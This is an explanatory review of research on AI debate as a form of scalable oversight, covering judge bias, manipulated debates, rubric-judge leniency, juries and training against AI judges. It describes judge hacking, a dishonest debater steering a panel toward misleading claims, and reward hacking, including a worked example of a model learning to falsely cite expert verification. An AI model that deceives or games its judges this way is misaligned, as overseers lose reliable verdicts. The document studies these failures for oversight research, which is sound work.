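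Carro and colleagues suggest an explanation from human psychology. Lying takes effort and often produces longer, more elaborate accounts, which may look like better arguments. They add that it's unclear whether this applies to AI systems.

Quality and persuasiveness may also appear to conflict because different models judged them. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which may have shared the debaters' views, chose the winners after reading whole debates, while GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments.

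The result doesn't show that models reason better when they argue against their beliefs, because no criterion directly assessed whether the premises were enough to justify the conclusion. The criterion closest to logic was evidence, which covered the use of facts and examples. The 2017 taxonomy places two other criteria, clarity and global relevance, under rhetoric and dialectic respectively.

Rewarding debaters for the rated quality of their arguments can favour arguing against their own views. Suppose a judge compares a model's arguments for and against the model's own view and prefers the one against it 60% of the time. If developers give the preferred argument 1 point and the other −1, the model earns 0.2 on average for arguing against its view and −0.2 for arguing for it. If the model can choose its side, training will teach it to defend what it doesn't believe. If developers assign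 the sides, the reward will still favour a debater that doesn't believe its case over an equally able one that does.

The questions had no agreed answers, so this doesn't show that highly rated arguments tend to be false. Carro and colleagues suggest telling human judges about the patterns they found, but it isn't clear how a judge should use the pattern about quality. Marking down clear, relevant arguments because they might be insincere would also penalize honest debaters who write well.

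### Detective debates with one side rewritten

Liu and colleagues swayed human judges by rewriting one side's speeches in detective debates, which did have right answers. The 68 debates covered four short mysteries. Each side gave three speeches. In the first it retold the facts, in the second it accused either the culprit or an innocent suspect, and in the third it replied to its opponent.

Each story had one ordinary debate and 16 manipulated ones, made by applying four kinds of manipulation to each side in two versions. The researchers rewrote only the speeches the manipulated side gave after its opening.

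| Manipulation | What the rewritten speeches did | Shift towards that side (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept returning to a point from the opening as the standard for everything else | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Relied on one of seven fallacies, such as misrepresenting the opponent | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Described ordinary facts in legal or technical language | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
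| Extra length | Added a second reason, with supporting facts | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

The researchers recruited 400 people online and offered a bonus for identifying the culprit. They excluded 31, nearly all for reading implausibly fast, which left 369. None of the participants saw the original story.

The overall shift of 8.6 points has a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2. No single manipulation had a statistically significant effect, as the intervals in the table show, and the differences between the manipulations' effects could easily be due to chance. The study is evidence that this general sort of manipulation can work, but it can't show whether any one manipulation, such as jargon, works by itself.

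People chose the first speaker's suspect 66.9% of the time when the first speaker used a manipulation, and 49.7% of the time when the second speaker did. The overall figure is half the gap between these two rates. In the ordinary debates, people chose the first speaker's suspect 70.8% of the time, so manipulation by the first speaker didn't visibly help. But only 72 people read an ordinary debate, which is too few to tell whether manipulation works better for the second speaker.

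Liu and colleagues tested each debate on six AI judges and regenerated it until at least one judge moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. This favours manipulations that work on a judge, as training does, so the 8.6 points may be a better guide to what training could produce than to the effect of typical jargon or fallacies in AI writing.

Some of the shift may have been a reasonable response to evidence, since the longer speeches contained a genuine extra reason. The opponents also could not expose the manipulation, or object if they were misrepresented, because the researchers left their speeches unchanged from the ordinary debate. The experiment shows what judges miss on their own, but in debate an opponent is supposed to point such things out.

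Few people recognised the manipulation. About 55% of those who read a manipulated debate said they had noticed bias, compared with 49% of those who read an ordinary one. Only 30% could say which side was manipulative. This group sided with the manipulative side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, but they were asked to identify it after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Those who identified the manipulative side were no better than others at finding the culprit, and being familiar with the particular bias didn't help people resist it.

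Accuracy was 63% when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker, the opposite of what Carro and colleagues found with an AI judge. But each mystery had a fixed speaking order, with the culprit's accuser first in two mysteries and second in the other two, so the two where the accuser spoke first could just have been easier.

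The researchers' screening of the debates also shows how little a high quality score can mean. An AI judge scored each side out of 5 for clarity, organisation, evidence, argumentation, responsiveness and conduct. Both sides needed at least 27 points out of 30, which counts as excellent under the rubric. Every debate in the study passed, so speeches built around deliberate fallacies got excellent scores, as did every case against an innocent suspect.

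Adding up the scores makes it easier for a fallacious speech to pass, because a speech that gets only 2 out of 5 for argumentation can still reach 27 if it is perfect on everything else. The researchers used the judge's feedback to regenerate any debate that failed, so the scores don't show how often a fallacious speech would pass at the first attempt, though a debater in training also gets many attempts.

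### When a judge applies many criteria at once

Scoring with a rubric can go wrong before the scores are added up. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) found that AI judges apply a rule more leniently when they see it among other rules.

Six AI judges read 500 exchanges between a user and an AI system, and decided whether the system had broken any of 57 rules. The researchers had simplified the rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. The judges assessed all the rules together and also assessed each one in a separate request. Breaking any rule counts as breaking the set, so if the verdict is 1 for a violation, 0 for no violation and ½ for unsure, the verdict on the whole set $C$ should equal the highest verdict on any single rule $c_i$:

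$$Y_C=\max_i Y_{c_i}.$$

Liao and colleagues describe a case in which a parent asked whether it was safe to give a 10-year-old melatonin for sleep. The AI system said that it was generally safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. The judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, found a violation when it saw only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when it saw all 57 rules, including that one.

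The judges contradicted themselves on roughly 10% to 30% of the exchanges when given two rules, and on 40% to 80% when given all 57. Almost all the significant changes on individual rules were cases of the judges becoming more lenient. Many of the largest changes were on rules about style, such as being warm or concise, but the judges also became more lenient on a rule about preventing imminent harm.

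The judges' verdicts on the individual rules changed. The judges weren't simply bad at combining verdicts, because when they had to give one on every rule before the overall verdict, the overall verdict almost always matched the individual ones.

This doesn't show which verdicts were right. The judges may have been too strict when they saw one rule at a time. If each check wrongly found a violation 1% of the time, and the mistakes were independent, 44% of faultless replies would fail at least one of 57 checks. This could explain some of the growth in inconsistency as the number of rules rose, though not the leniency on individual rules.

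Debate rubrics could have the same problem. A judge might reject an unsupported premise when asked only about the premises, but accept it when also asked whether the debater was clear, polite and responsive. The judge in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics debates had several instructions to follow at once. If it became lenient about unproved theorems, debaters would have a reason to invent them. Liao and colleagues found the effect with as few as two rules, but they tested rules for AI behaviour rather than criteria for arguments, so the size of the effect might be different.

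### Scoring criteria separately, and other remedies

The obvious remedy is to ask about each criterion in a separate request. Pan and colleagues (2026), cited by Liao and colleagues, found that AI models were better at assessing whether a response met a rubric when they considered each criterion separately. The disadvantage is that a rubric with ten criteria needs ten requests for every argument.

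Separate scores are still only as good as the criteria. Carro and colleagues asked about each criterion separately, and their judge still preferred arguments for views the models rejected. Somebody also has to combine the scores, and one option is to require a minimum for each criterion instead of a minimum total. If Bob needed at least 2 for logic and at least 2 for dialectic, neither of his replies would pass, however moving the story about his sister was. A minimum stops good style from making up for bad logic only if the judge notices the bad logic. The 2024 survey describes research on minimum standards like this, much of it about detecting fallacies.

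Developers can use fewer requests by putting all the criteria in one and telling the judge to go through them in turn. When Liao and colleagues tried this, requiring a written verdict on every rule made three of the six judges more consistent and two less consistent, so developers would have to test the approach on the judge they planned to use.

Training a judge to be consistent helped more. Liao and colleagues rewarded one judge, Gemma 4 31B, when its verdict on the whole set of rules matched the verdicts it had originally given on the separate rules. On new exchanges, its rate of inconsistency fell from 71% to 38%. It changed about 36% of its overall verdicts but fewer than 4% of its verdicts on individual rules, so it hadn't become consistent by relaxing them. But a consistent judge can still be inaccurate, for example if it always mistakes jargon for evidence. The researchers say they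 could equally have trained the separate verdicts to match the overall one. They didn't test whether a more consistent judge trains better models.

Liao and colleagues also tried improving the rules by having one AI agent look for cases the rules left ambiguous and another revise the rules to settle them. With the two best revised sets, the judge went from inconsistent to consistent on 17.8% and 21.4% of all exchanges, and from consistent to inconsistent on about 4%. Both sets made explicit which rules take priority. A debate rubric could similarly specify that no amount of clarity makes up for an unsupported premise. Liao and colleagues warn that people should check any rules revised this way, because a clearer rule may no longer mean what its writers intended.

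Liu and colleagues suggest giving human judges checklists like those proposed for courtrooms, so that they assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before giving a verdict. They haven't tested the checklists in AI debates, but there is some indirect evidence that they might help in the reasons people gave for their verdicts. People who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on anything else.

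Most of that difference came from one story, about a stolen necklace, in which the thief's heels had left marks in the carpet. In that story, people who relied on physical evidence were right 85% of the time, compared with 25% for the others. In the story about a missing quarterback, they did slightly worse than the others. Relying on physical evidence didn't protect people from manipulation either. When one side was manipulative, people who relied on physical evidence chose that side 69% of the time, compared with 62% for everyone who explained their verdict.

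## Do debates bring judges closer to the truth, and do panels do better?

A judge who misreads the quality of an argument may still reach the right answer if the opponent supplies what the judge missed. Researchers measure how often this happens by using questions with known answers and comparing judges' accuracy after a debate with a baseline. Whether debate improves accuracy can depend on the baseline, which may be the same judges' accuracy before the debate, judges' accuracy with no help, or their accuracy after consultancy.

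### Early experiments with a hidden text

In most early experiments, which Carro and colleagues review in their 2026 paper, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. The questions often came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test with long passages, and hiding the passage was a simple way to make the debaters know more than the judge. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that people judged more accurately after debates of this kind than after consultancy. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models also helped weaker AI judges, and that judges did better still when the researchers optimised the debaters to be persuasive.

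Some of this gain may have come from the quotes themselves, since a judge who reads a sentence from the passage learns something new even if the argument around it is poor.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues added a baseline to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) in which an AI judge answered the question without a debate. When the debaters had no text that was hidden from the judge, debate didn't consistently beat these direct answers. According to Carro and colleagues, debate could make judges less accurate when they were much weaker than the debaters, or when judge and debaters were the same model.

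### Strong opinions about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked whether debate helps judges who already hold strong beliefs. They note that people reached up to 88% accuracy in Khan and colleagues' experiments, but those experiments used reading passages, about which people rarely have firm opinions. They chose 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. A general belief isn't enough to judge these claims. Someone may correctly believe that masks help and still not know whether homemade cloth masks are worse than surgical ones.

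The study recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics as judges, from 650 candidates. Each judge said whether a claim was true, gave a confidence from 0 to 100, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy, and then answered again. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, with source documents to cite, and the judge could ask it questions. The consultant argued for the right answer about half the time. The study included 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

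| Judges | Accuracy before → after debate | Accuracy before → after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Mainstream judges started out barely more accurate than sceptics on specific claims, and debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points. Rahman and colleagues emphasise a 15.2-point benefit for mainstream judges, which is the gap between their final accuracy after debate and after consultancy. About half of that gap arose because consultancy made those judges less accurate. The 4.7-point gap among sceptics could be due to chance, and so could the difference between the two groups.

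The results for consultancy depend heavily on how often the consultant is right. The study's figures imply that judges ended up 84% accurate when the consultant argued for the truth and 37% accurate when it argued for a falsehood. If judges reacted the same way to a consultant who was right 70% of the time, consultancy would do as well as debate. This supports the complaint by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues that a consultant who is wrong half the time is a weak baseline.

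Debate also improved judges' confidence, which Rahman and colleagues measured with a score that rewards confidence in right answers and penalises confidence in wrong ones. After debate, the score rose by about 15 points in both groups. After consultancy, it rose by 6.9 points among sceptics, which could be due to chance, and fell by 12.6 among mainstream judges. Judges were still overconfident. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Somebody who always reported 50% would score 0.25.

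The researchers then replaced the people with GPT-4o. They gave each AI judge a persona matching one participant's age, gender, education, politics, type of home area and beliefs about COVID-19. These judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona, and 77.3% when the debaters didn't. People were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona 69.8%.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that judges with personas could help supervise the most advanced models. But these figures compare accuracy after the debate, so they don't show how much the debate added. A persona might have made the judge more accurate from the start. Personas did help GPT-4o imitate the participants after consultancy, when it agreed with the corresponding person 64.7% of the time with a persona and 52.2% without one. They didn't help after debates, when the figures were 66.1% and 67.9%.

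### Ten technologies that few people know about

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published experiments that used questions on which most people have only weak opinions. They chose ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement per pair. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that it paid for exploratory research and then gave up. Someone who thinks nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will tend to choose the false one.

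The 507 participants first said what they believed about the general topic, and about half were wrong. They then chose one of the two specific statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. Its turns were limited to 100 words, and it had no private documents. Each person judged only one exchange, so nobody could learn from earlier ones.

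Of the 92 people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, 38 (41.3%) were right before and 53 (57.6%) were right after. Nineteen switched from wrong to right, and four from right to wrong. If debate had no effect, a change this large would be unlikely (p = .028, after a correction for running many tests). Of the 80 people in the consultancy group, 41 were right before and 39 after; 16 switched from wrong to right, and 18 from right to wrong.

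The debate group happened to start well below 50%, so some improvement might be expected even if people simply guessed twice. Guessing wouldn't explain why 35% of those who were wrong changed their answer, compared with 11% of those who were right. Still, the final figure of 57.6% is modest, and a group of 92 people could easily reach it by guessing.

Two other groups also read debates before discussing them. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% among 127 people in one group, and from 50.5% to 54.3% among 105 people in the other. Neither rise is convincing by itself. But across all three groups, 157 of 324 people were right before reading the debate and 190 were right afterwards; 58 switched to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one. This suggests a gain of about ten points rather than sixteen, but one that is much harder to attribute to chance.

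Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit carries over to related questions. They had 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer a different one on the same topic, such as whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight. These people were right 58.4% of the time, which wasn't significantly better than guessing (p = 1.0). The researchers point out that people who answered the debated question did almost the same, at 57.6%. But the difference between the two groups is uncertain by around 14 points either way, so the benefit could carry over completely or not at all.

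### What confidence predicted

People who were confident after a debate were more likely to be right. Among people who had judged the debated question, accuracy was 61.3% overall and 75.0% for answers given with a confidence of at least 85, though only 27.6% of answers were that confident. Developers could therefore keep the confident verdicts and send the remaining questions to other judges.

Consultancy raised judges' average confidence from 57.4 to 73.4 without making them more accurate, while debate raised it from 58.2 to 67.9. A developer who chose between the two methods based on judges' confidence would therefore choose consultancy.

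People who were unsure before the debate seemed to gain about four points more than people who were sure, but the difference could be due to chance.

### Mixed results for AI judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges. Some judges answered as themselves, while others were told to hold a general belief. The belief was true for half of these judges and false for the other half, to imitate the mix of beliefs among people.

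| Judge | Own beliefs, before → after debate | Assigned beliefs, before → after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4%* | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1%* |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

Asterisks mark statistically significant changes. Three small open models, with four to eight billion parameters, became less accurate when they answered as themselves. Gemma-3-4B fell the most, from 72.3% without the debate to 47.5% with it.

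The averages for assigned beliefs combine opposite effects. When Claude Sonnet 4 had a true belief, debate raised its accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4%. When it had a false belief, debate lowered its accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1%. Consultancy did the reverse, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% for judges with true beliefs and raising it from 11% to 21% for those with false ones. Claude seems to have used the debate to find support for its existing belief, but to have deferred somewhat to a lone consultant. Gemini 2.5 Pro was better at correcting itself, and its accuracy with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

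It isn't clear that the models believed the views they were assigned. Their instructions were to answer authentically from the assigned point of view, but also to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some of the results may show how a model handles conflicting instructions rather than how it responds to arguments.

### Why do the two studies disagree about AI judges?

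Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges with personas were eight points more accurate than people, but the AI judges with assigned beliefs in the 2026 study ended up about as accurate as people. Debate also beat consultancy for every AI judge that Rahman and colleagues tested, but not for Claude Sonnet 4 in the 2026 study.

The comparison with people probably differs because of how firmly the judges held their beliefs. In the 2026 study, the AI judges' first answers matched their assigned general belief 87% of the time, compared with 67% for people, so the false beliefs made the AI judges far more stubborn than the people they stood in for. The COVID-19 personas constrained the judges' answers less, since a general view about masks doesn't determine what somebody thinks about a particular kind of mask. Without personas, all five models in the table finished well ahead of people in the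 2026 study too.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information. Rahman and colleagues' debaters could cite documents, while those in the 2026 study mostly repeated facts that the judges had probably seen in training. GPT-4o was a judge in both studies, which allows a rough check. Without a persona or assigned belief, it was right 69.8% of the time after Rahman and colleagues' debates about COVID-19 and 84.8% of the time after the 2026 study's debates about technology. The COVID-19 claims were apparently harder for it, so the documents had more to add. But debate can also help without documents, since it raised GPT-4o's accuracy by seven points in the 2026 study when the model had assigned beliefs.

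Another suggestion is that Claude Sonnet 4 is too similar in ability to the Claude Opus 4.5 debaters to learn from them. This fits the 2024 finding that debate can fail when the judge and debaters are the same model, but it fits less well with Rahman and colleagues' results, where GPT-4o judged debates between copies of itself and did better than after consultancy.

The disagreement about consultancy may simply reflect the choice of judge. Carro and colleagues tested consultancy with only one AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, and the table shows how much models differ. Running consultancy with GPT-4o on the technology questions would be an easy way to test this.

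### When a majority is better than one judge

If a single judge is right only slightly more often than not, several judges may do better. Suppose five judges each have a 60% chance of being right and their errors are independent. The majority is right when at least three of them are, which has a probability of

$$\binom{5}{3}0.6^3\,0.4^2+\binom{5}{4}0.6^4\,0.4+0.6^5=0.346+0.259+0.078\approx0.68.$$

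If each judge is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of five is right 68% of the time, and a majority of 25 is right 85% of the time. This is an example of the Condorcet jury theorem, which also implies that a panel does worse than a single judge when each judge is wrong more often than right. If each judge is right 40% of the time, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time, and a majority of 25 only 15%. If the judges always make the same mistakes, a panel of any size is exactly as accurate as one judge.

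Average accuracy doesn't show which of these cases applies. Suppose judges are 90% accurate on three fifths of questions, but only 15% accurate on the rest, which mislead nearly everyone. A single judge is then right 60% of the time. A majority of five is right 99% of the time on the ordinary questions and less than 3% of the time on the misleading ones, so its average is also about 60%, but its verdicts are more predictable. That predictability is dangerous in a recursive debate, where the debaters help choose which claim the judge rules on, because a dishonest debater who can steer the debate to a misleading claim would beat the panel almost every time.

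### Giving some votes more weight

In weighted voting, some judges count for more than others. Carro and colleagues weighted each person's vote by the confidence, from 0 to 100, that they reported after the debate. If judge $i$ chooses answer $v_i$ with confidence $c_i$, the winner is the answer $a$ with the highest total

$$W(a)=\sum_{i:\,v_i=a}c_i.$$

Suppose two judges choose Bali with confidences of 40 and 35, and a third chooses Alaska with a confidence of 90. Bali wins by majority, but Alaska wins by 90 to 75 when votes are weighted by confidence.

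Bayes' rule gives different weights. If the judges are independent and a judge is right with probability $p$ whichever answer is correct, that judge's vote multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by $p/(1-p)$, so the vote's weight should be $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A judge who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds by 9. Five judges who are each right 60% of the time together multiply them by $1.5^5$, or about 7.6, so the 90% judge should outvote all five. With weights of 90 and 60, any two of the five would outvote the 90% judge.

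However, the Bayesian weights depend on accurate track records, and confidence is a poor substitute. In the 2026 study, people who reported a confidence of at least 85 were right only 75% of the time. Weighting by confidence may also reward debaters for making their supporters on the panel feel certain.

### Panels of people

Carro and colleagues formed their voting panels after the experiments by sorting 216 people who had read debates individually into 72 groups of three. The members of each group had read the same debate. The table compares these panels with people who discussed the debate, and with some of the AI panels. The voting rows give the accuracy of the group's answer, and the discussion rows give the average accuracy of individual members.

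| Panel | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Three people, weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Two to four people, discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| One person with two AI models, discussion | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | – |
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, weighted vote | 52.5% | 55.3% | – |
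| Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Seven varied AI judges, discussion | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

Weighted voting did best among people, but its lead over majority voting comes from two of the 72 groups. Both kinds of vote improved by a statistically significant amount after the debate (p = .028). This shows that debate helped the panels, but not that panels are better than single judges, because the test compared each panel's result with its own result before the debate.

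Majority voting also accounts for part of the improvement. Across the three groups of people who read debates, individual accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of about 10 points. If those people had voted in independent groups of three, the majority's accuracy would have risen from 47.7% to 62.8%, a gain of about 15 points. A better measure of what the panel adds is the gap between the majority's final accuracy and that of individuals, which is about four points in this calculation. The actual majority vote reached 62.5%, close to the predicted 62.8%.

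Discussion did not clearly improve accuracy. The human groups talked in a chat that a coordinator closed after three to ten minutes. Accuracy stayed almost the same, while average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1. In the mixed groups, each person talked with two AI models, one assigned to each side. Their accuracy rose by about three points, which could be due to chance.

### Panels of AI judges

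No kind of voting significantly improved the accuracy of AI panels, and panels of seven weren't significantly better than panels of three. For weighted votes, the researchers adjusted the models' confidence scores before adding them up.

The experiment's design made it hard for voting to improve accuracy. The researchers gave true beliefs to two of the three judges in half the panels, and false beliefs to two of the three in the other half. Since the judges rarely abandoned their assigned beliefs, most panels in the first half were right and most in the second half were wrong, so accuracy averaged around 50%. This shows that voting can't correct an error that most judges share, but it provides little evidence about panels of AI judges that haven't been assigned beliefs.

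Discussion among copies of Claude Sonnet 4 mostly produced conformity. In panels of three, 25.1% of judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer during discussion, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, 53.8% of minority judges changed their answer. Accuracy in those panels fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, mainly because panels in which most judges had held true beliefs settled on wrong answers.

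Minority judges who were right switched to the majority's position more often than minority judges who were wrong (25.8% vs. 17.7% in panels of three, and 16.5% vs. 8.6% in panels of seven). Carro and colleagues suggest that incorrect positions may have been more persuasive, which would count against the hope that lies are harder to defend than to refute. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference was not statistically significant after they controlled for the judges' confidence (p = .22).

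Varied panels, which used up to five different models and gave each judge a randomly chosen demographic profile, did better. In panels of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = .006), and wrong minorities gave way more often than right ones. But the debate had slightly lowered accuracy before the discussion, so these panels finished only three percentage points above where they began. The researchers can't say whether the different models or the profiles made the difference, and they didn't test voting in varied panels.

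### Can a varied jury resist manipulation?

The main theoretical reason for using a jury is to protect against judge hacking. A debater trained against one judge can learn whatever sways that judge, much as the rewritten speeches in Liu and colleagues' detective debates swayed people. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury may reduce this risk.

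Suppose three judges are normally right 90% of the time, but jargon always fools the first, length always fools the second, and a confident tone always fools the third. A dishonest debater who uses jargon fools one judge, but the majority is still right whenever the other two are, which is 81% of the time. If jargon fooled all three, the debater would always win. But a debater who combines jargon with length fools two judges and wins. A varied panel makes manipulation harder to learn, but training may still find a combination that works.

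A jury also can't correct a bias that nearly everybody has. If most people find claims with a negative tone less likely, as one commenter on prover-estimator debate imagined, adding jurors only makes the wrong verdict more certain. Voudouris and his co-authors accept that larger panels don't help when judges share a bias. Asking one AI judge the same question many times and averaging its verdicts has the same limitation.

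Jurors therefore need to make different mistakes, and differences in age or politics don't guarantee that. Developers could check by testing jurors on questions with known answers. Two jurors who are each wrong 40% of the time should both be wrong on 16% of questions if their errors are independent, and on 40% if they always err together.

Carro and colleagues also cite research priorities from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) as support for panels. But UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* lists open questions on the matter and contains no argument for diverse juries. The questions include whether training signals would improve if developers weighted people's ratings by confidence, pooled several people's ratings, or let raters talk first.

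The 2026 experiments don't test a jury against manipulation either. The debaters argued for fixed statements and weren't trained against the judges, so the results show how panels do on typical questions. Voudouris and his co-authors think the crucial test is how a jury does on the worst claims a debater could steer it towards.

### Debate rules that allow for wrong verdicts

Developers could change the debate so that an honest argument survives some of the judge's errors, instead of trying to remove those errors. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from UK AISI, proposes a rule for this. It assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, but that nobody knows which ones.

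Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may mark up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all possible questions as ones the judge would get wrong. If the debate reaches a marked question, Bob chooses the judge's answer. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if she has an argument that would survive any set of errors of that size.

Bob can't list every question he wants to mark, so the post suggests using a copy of him, made at the start of the debate, to say whether each question is marked. The developers test the copy on randomly chosen questions to make sure it doesn't mark too many. But Bob would have to work out in advance which questions might matter.

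The rule may also be too hard on Alice, because any particular topic is a tiny fraction of everything a judge might be asked about. Suppose there are 10,000 possible questions and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, so Bob can mark 100. If only 50 of the questions involve passports, he can mark them all and win any debate about passports. One commenter raised this problem with an example from computer science, assuming that Bob sees the topic before he chooses which questions to mark.

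The fraction also depends on which questions are asked. A judge or jury might be wrong on only 1% of ordinary questions, while debaters learn to steer towards strange questions that mostly fall within that 1%. Developers could measure errors on the questions that trained debaters actually raise, but they would need to know the right answers. One suggestion, made in reply to a comment about this, was to have teams of experts spend much longer on a sample of questions. Another was to raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stopped making useful progress and then lower it slightly, which would base the safety margin on what still allowed useful progress rather than on how often judges are wrong.

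## What happens when AI systems are trained on the judge's verdicts?

A judge who is wrong on 1% of ordinary questions can be wrong far more often by the end of training. Training makes a model produce more of whatever the judge rewards, including the wrong answers the judge accepts.

Suppose Alice solves mathematics problems and an AI judge decides whether each solution is correct. She nearly always works through the problem. These solutions are right 70% of the time, and the judge accepts 70% of them. Once in a thousand attempts, she guesses instead and says an expert has verified the answer. The guesses are right 40% of the time, but the judge accepts 95% of them. Before training, this weakness hardly affects the judge's accuracy.

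In a simple model of reinforcement learning, each training step multiplies the odds of a behaviour by $e^{\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the extra reward it earns over the alternative. Here $\Delta$ is 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25, so the odds of guessing grow by 28% at each step. After 28 steps, Alice invokes the expert in about half her solutions. Her average reward has risen from 0.70 to 0.83, while her accuracy has fallen from 70% to 54%. After 56 steps she almost always guesses.

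Kenton and colleagues found signs that a trick like this also works on new problems. They repeated their mathematics experiment with a fifth of the training problems. A model trained on the true answers then earned much less reward on new problems than one trained on the full set, but the drop was much smaller for a model trained on an AI judge's verdicts. They suggest this is because a judge's weaknesses are similar from one problem to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific to the problem.

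Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the first clear gain in judges' accuracy from training debaters in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). An earlier attempt at Anthropic had found none. Their debaters defended assigned answers to reading questions, and half of those answers were wrong. The study therefore measured how accurate the judge was, but Michael said in his talk that the goal is a model that gives more accurate answers itself.

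### Google DeepMind's experiment

Kenton and colleagues measured the model's own answers. One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both Alice, who solved a problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard competition for school students. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 66% of the problems on its own. The debating model started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers never updated the judge, and they used the true answers only for measurement.

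Both debaters could reason privately before writing. The judge then gave eight independent verdicts on each debate. Alice's reward $r$ was the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's was $1-r$. Averaging reduces the effect of random variation in the verdicts, but not of the judge's systematic mistakes.

To train both roles at once, the system picked one turn in the debate at random, generated several versions of it and continued the debate from each version to the end. It then updated the model using only the rewards for that turn. About half of each batch trained Alice and half trained Bob. Debate needed more steps to reach its best accuracy because of this split and because the researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep training stable.

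The study compared debate with two other kinds of training. In the baseline, the judge read Alice's solution with no critic. In the second, a program rewarded Alice whenever her answer matched the true one, which gave a rough ceiling on performance. The baseline is a better stand-in for ordinary training than consultancy with assigned answers.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
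| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The share of the gap that debate recovered is its gain over the baseline divided by the gain from training on true answers:

$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6}=\frac{2.1}{4.7}\approx 45\%.$$

That percentage is uncertain because the ceiling comes from a single training run. Debate would have recovered 37% of the gap if the true ceiling were one point higher, and 57% if it were one point lower. The researchers put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

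The baseline's accuracy peaked and then fell, while accuracy under debate stayed near its peak for many more training steps. This difference matters more than the two-point gain. Developers could stop training the baseline at its best point if they knew the answers, but then they wouldn't need an AI judge. Without the answers, they would see only that Alice's reward was still going up.

### How reliable the judge stayed

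Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 if every verdict is right, about 0 if the verdicts have nothing to do with correctness, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. Suppose the judge accepts $a$ right solutions and rejects $b$, and accepts $c$ wrong solutions and rejects $d$. Then

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(a+c)(b+d)(c+d)}}.$$

For example, suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right. A judge who accepts 68 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones gives 83 correct verdicts and has an MCC of 0.53. If Alice becomes more persuasive and the judge accepts 74 right solutions and 22 wrong ones, 77 verdicts are still correct, but the MCC falls to 0.24. Because most solutions are right, accuracy stays fairly high even though the judge now accepts almost all the wrong ones.

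In the baseline, the judge's MCC fell steadily as Alice's reward rose. With a critic, it stayed stable for much longer.

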